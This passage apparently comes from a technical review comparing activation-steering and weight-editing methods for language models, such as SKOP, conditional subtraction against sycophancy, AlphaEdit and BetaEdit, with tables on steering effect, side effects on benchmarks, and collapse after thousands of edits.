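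Their method, SKOP, protects fewer gaps. In each attention head, it identifies the few focus tokens that together receive 80% of the attention on ordinary tasks, and protects only the gaps between these tokens and the rest. It averages

M = (kₐ − k_b)(kₐ − k_b)ᵀ

over pairs in which a is a focus token and b is not. The quantity rᵀMr then measures how strongly the vector changes those gaps. SKOP puts the leading eigenvectors of M, enough to cover 90% of the total, into a matrix U and steers with

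r̃ = r − UUᵀr

Attention can still move among the focus tokens, which is probably how the vector keeps its effect. SKOP makes this correction only in the 20% of heads where the original vector, r, would disturb attention most, and steers the other heads with r unchanged.

The table shows results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for SKOP, methods with no gate, and two methods whose steering depends on the input. The behaviour score averages three ratings, each from 1 to 4, for power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). General ability is the average accuracy on four benchmarks, including GSM8K.

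| Method | Depends on the input | Behaviour score | TruthfulQA | General ability | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 1.83 | 46.1 | 59.6 | 75.2 |
| CAA | No | 2.46 | 76.8 | 20.3 | 14.0 |
| DISCO-Q | No | 2.61 | 66.1 | 26.6 | 22.5 |
| CAST | Yes | 2.08 | 58.2 | 38.9 | 41.8 |
| SADI | Yes | 2.43 | 75.9 | 45.4 | 58.6 |
| SKOP | No | 2.60 | 65.9 | 55.5 | 66.6 |

DISCO-Q is the fairest comparison because it adds the same kind of vector to the queries without the correction. SKOP keeps nearly all of DISCO-Q's steering effect and avoids most of the damage. The gap would probably be smaller at lower strengths, because Luo and colleagues chose each method's strength based only on its steering effect.

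CAST's low scores reflect a bad gate, since the 33 points it lost on GSM8K must come from misfires. A gate that stayed shut on maths problems would lose nothing there, while SKOP lost almost 9 points. SKOP has the better edit in this comparison, but CAST's result is weak evidence of what a good gate could add to SKOP.

### Subtracting only what is there

*THESIS-MoE* makes the size of the edit depend on the activation. Its direction d is the average difference between activations when the user states a belief and when the user doesn't, with the answer held fixed. If d̂ is this direction scaled to length 1 and o is the output of a model component, the constant and conditional versions are

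o′ = o − c‖d‖ d̂

o′ = o − c(o · d̂) d̂

The constant version subtracts the same amount from every activation, while the conditional version subtracts c times the activation's component along d̂. At c = 1, an activation with 6 units along d̂ loses all 6, and one with none is unchanged. When c is above 1, the edit reverses the component's sign. The dot product o · d̂ acts as a soft gate, but it depends on the edit's own direction, so changing that direction also changes the gate.

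Both versions use the same direction and act on the same components of three mixture-of-experts models. The table also includes a learned gate that scales a constant subtraction. Each cell gives the percentage of the user's influence that the method removed, followed by the scores on GSM8K, MMLU and TruthfulQA as percentages of the unedited model's scores.

| Method | OLMoE | Qwen1.5-MoE | Granite |
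|---|---|---|---|
| Constant subtraction | 42 / 72 / 92 / 101 | 31 / 65 / 93 / 98 | 38 / 75 / 99 / 93 |
| Conditional subtraction | 77 / 100 / 86 / 102 | 87 / 92 / 85 / 86 | 60 / 103 / 80 / 66 |
| Learned gate | 90 / 115 / 82 / 98 | 63 / 111 / 85 / 96 | 32 / 115 / 89 / 96 |

Conditional subtraction removed 1.6 to 2.8 times as much of the user's influence as the constant version and preserved GSM8K performance far better. It did worse on MMLU in all three models, partly because it removed more sycophancy. The learned gate did better than conditional subtraction on OLMoE. On Qwen and Granite, the gate removed much less but preserved TruthfulQA performance better.

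The MMLU losses suggest that the edit acts even when the user has not stated a belief, since exam questions contain no such belief. This is possibly because the formula measures the component along d̂ from zero. If a neutral question typically has 2 units along d̂, the edit removes those too. Measuring from the average for neutral questions would avoid this. The GSM8K scores are also a limited test, because the edit acts only at the answer token and does not change any earlier reasoning.

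### Can a gentler edit replace the gate?

No projection can make a weight edit distinguish between prompts that share a key. AlphaEdit normally takes its keys from the same place as ROME, so prompts about Michael Jordan's sport and his birthplace share a key, and any change to W shifts both outputs by the same amount. Adding that key to the sample would protect the question about his birthplace, but it would also prevent the edit to his sport. A gate that takes the whole question as input can distinguish between the two.

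Protection for other inputs depends on the sample. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, point out that Wikipedia is mostly encyclopaedic prose, so a sample from it leaves the directions that matter for maths and code largely unprotected. They instead have the model write its own sample, starting each text from a single random token, and collect the keys. This takes about two hours per model and leaves the editing method unchanged.

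The choice of sample made a large difference. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits in batches, Qwen3-8B scored 10.9% on GSM8K with the Wikipedia sample and 79.9% with the self-written one. In a smaller test, the team made 2,000 MEMIT edits to OLMo-2, a model whose training data are public. Replacing Wikipedia with a sample from those data raised the GSM8K score from 35.2% to 48.5% and the score on a coding test from 14.0% to 23.8%, though the edits themselves became somewhat less effective. Weight edits therefore do some of their damage to abilities that the sample left out.

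SKOP seems less sensitive to its sample. It also needs examples of ordinary tasks, but Luo and colleagues found that 250 were enough to recover much of the lost ability, and that examples from a single domain worked about as well as a mixture. That makes sense if the pattern SKOP protects, in which a few tokens get most of the attention, is common to many tasks. But SKOP doesn't protect all tasks equally. When the model had to find a fact in a 16,000-token text while being steered with a formatting vector, accuracy was 88.2% with SKOP and 72.6% with DISCO-Q, compared with 97.8% without steering.

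A wider comparison also gives little support for doing without a gate. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) compares 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 models. Trained edits generally did less damage for the same effect than edits computed from average activations, so the design of the edit matters. However, side effects still tended to grow with the strength of the effect, and any activation method that had a stronger effect than a written prompt also had more side effects.

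Even A-PSR, which combines a trained direction with a gate that varies by token, made answers less relevant to the user's request than prompting did. On Gemma-2-2B, it raised the expression of the target concept by 1.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.96 for the prompt, but it lowered relevance by 0.48, compared with 0.11. As with factual edits, the model seems to combine words in the prompt more easily with everything else it has to do.

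### Small leaks over thousands of edits

AlphaEdit's guarantee is only approximate even for the sampled keys. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) notes that K₀K₀ᵀ usually has no eigenvalue of exactly zero, and so no exact null space. Fang and colleagues treat eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero. The sampled keys have small components along those directions, so each edit changes their outputs slightly. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) adds that a finite sample can only estimate the null space.

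Liu and colleagues measured this leakage as the total change in the outputs for the sampled keys,

‖(W + Δ)K₀ − WK₀‖

and found that it grew over 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, often exceeding MEMIT's. AlphaEdit drops the penalty on changes to preserved outputs because the projection is supposed to make it unnecessary. When the projection leaks, nothing else in the method directly limits the damage to those outputs.

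They then made up to 10,000 CounterFact edits one at a time. The table gives the percentage of edited prompts for which the new answer was the most probable. All three editors also protected their earlier edits.

| Editor | Llama-3-8B, 300 edits | 5,000 | 10,000 | GPT-J-6B, 300 edits | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.3 | 87.1 | 0 | 97.8 | 74.5 | 27.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 0 | 0 | 98.9 | 95.9 | 82.6 |
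| BetaEdit | 96.8 | 89.0 | 73.2 | 98.8 | 96.6 | 86.0 |

A score of zero here means the edits have broken the model. On Llama, AlphaEdit collapsed sooner than MEMIT, but on GPT-J it lasted much longer, so the projection doesn't reliably delay collapse. BetaEdit restores the penalty and recomputes the projection every 1,000 edits so that it also covers earlier edits. Without either of these changes, Llama had collapsed by 5,000 edits.

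The repair preserves general ability better than neighbouring facts. After 10,000 edits, BetaEdit's Llama still scored 57.4 on MMLU, compared with 59.0 after 5,000. But its specificity, measured here as the share of near negatives answered correctly, was 10.2%, less than half the unedited model's 21.8%. BetaEdit also relies on each edit having its own subject. When Liu and colleagues took keys from the prompt's last token, which is often a common word such as "is", only 54.7% of edits to Llama worked after 300 edits, and the model had collapsed by 2,000.

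Larger batches postpone AlphaEdit's collapse. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit, with 100 edits per batch, was stable up to 3,000 edits but declined after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also made the model worse at reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and refusing unsafe requests. AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven on newer model families, including Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Phi-3.

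Ren and colleagues also found that editing preserved general ability but damaged nearby facts in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length. After 100 successive edits with AlphaEdit, the model solved maths problems about as well as before. But its score on zsRE's locality questions fell from 15.5% to 8.0% under sequential editing. With selective contextual reasoning, which leaves the weights alone, the score stayed at 15.5%. The model also gave the new answer to 90% of the edited questions with this method, compared with 46% with AlphaEdit.
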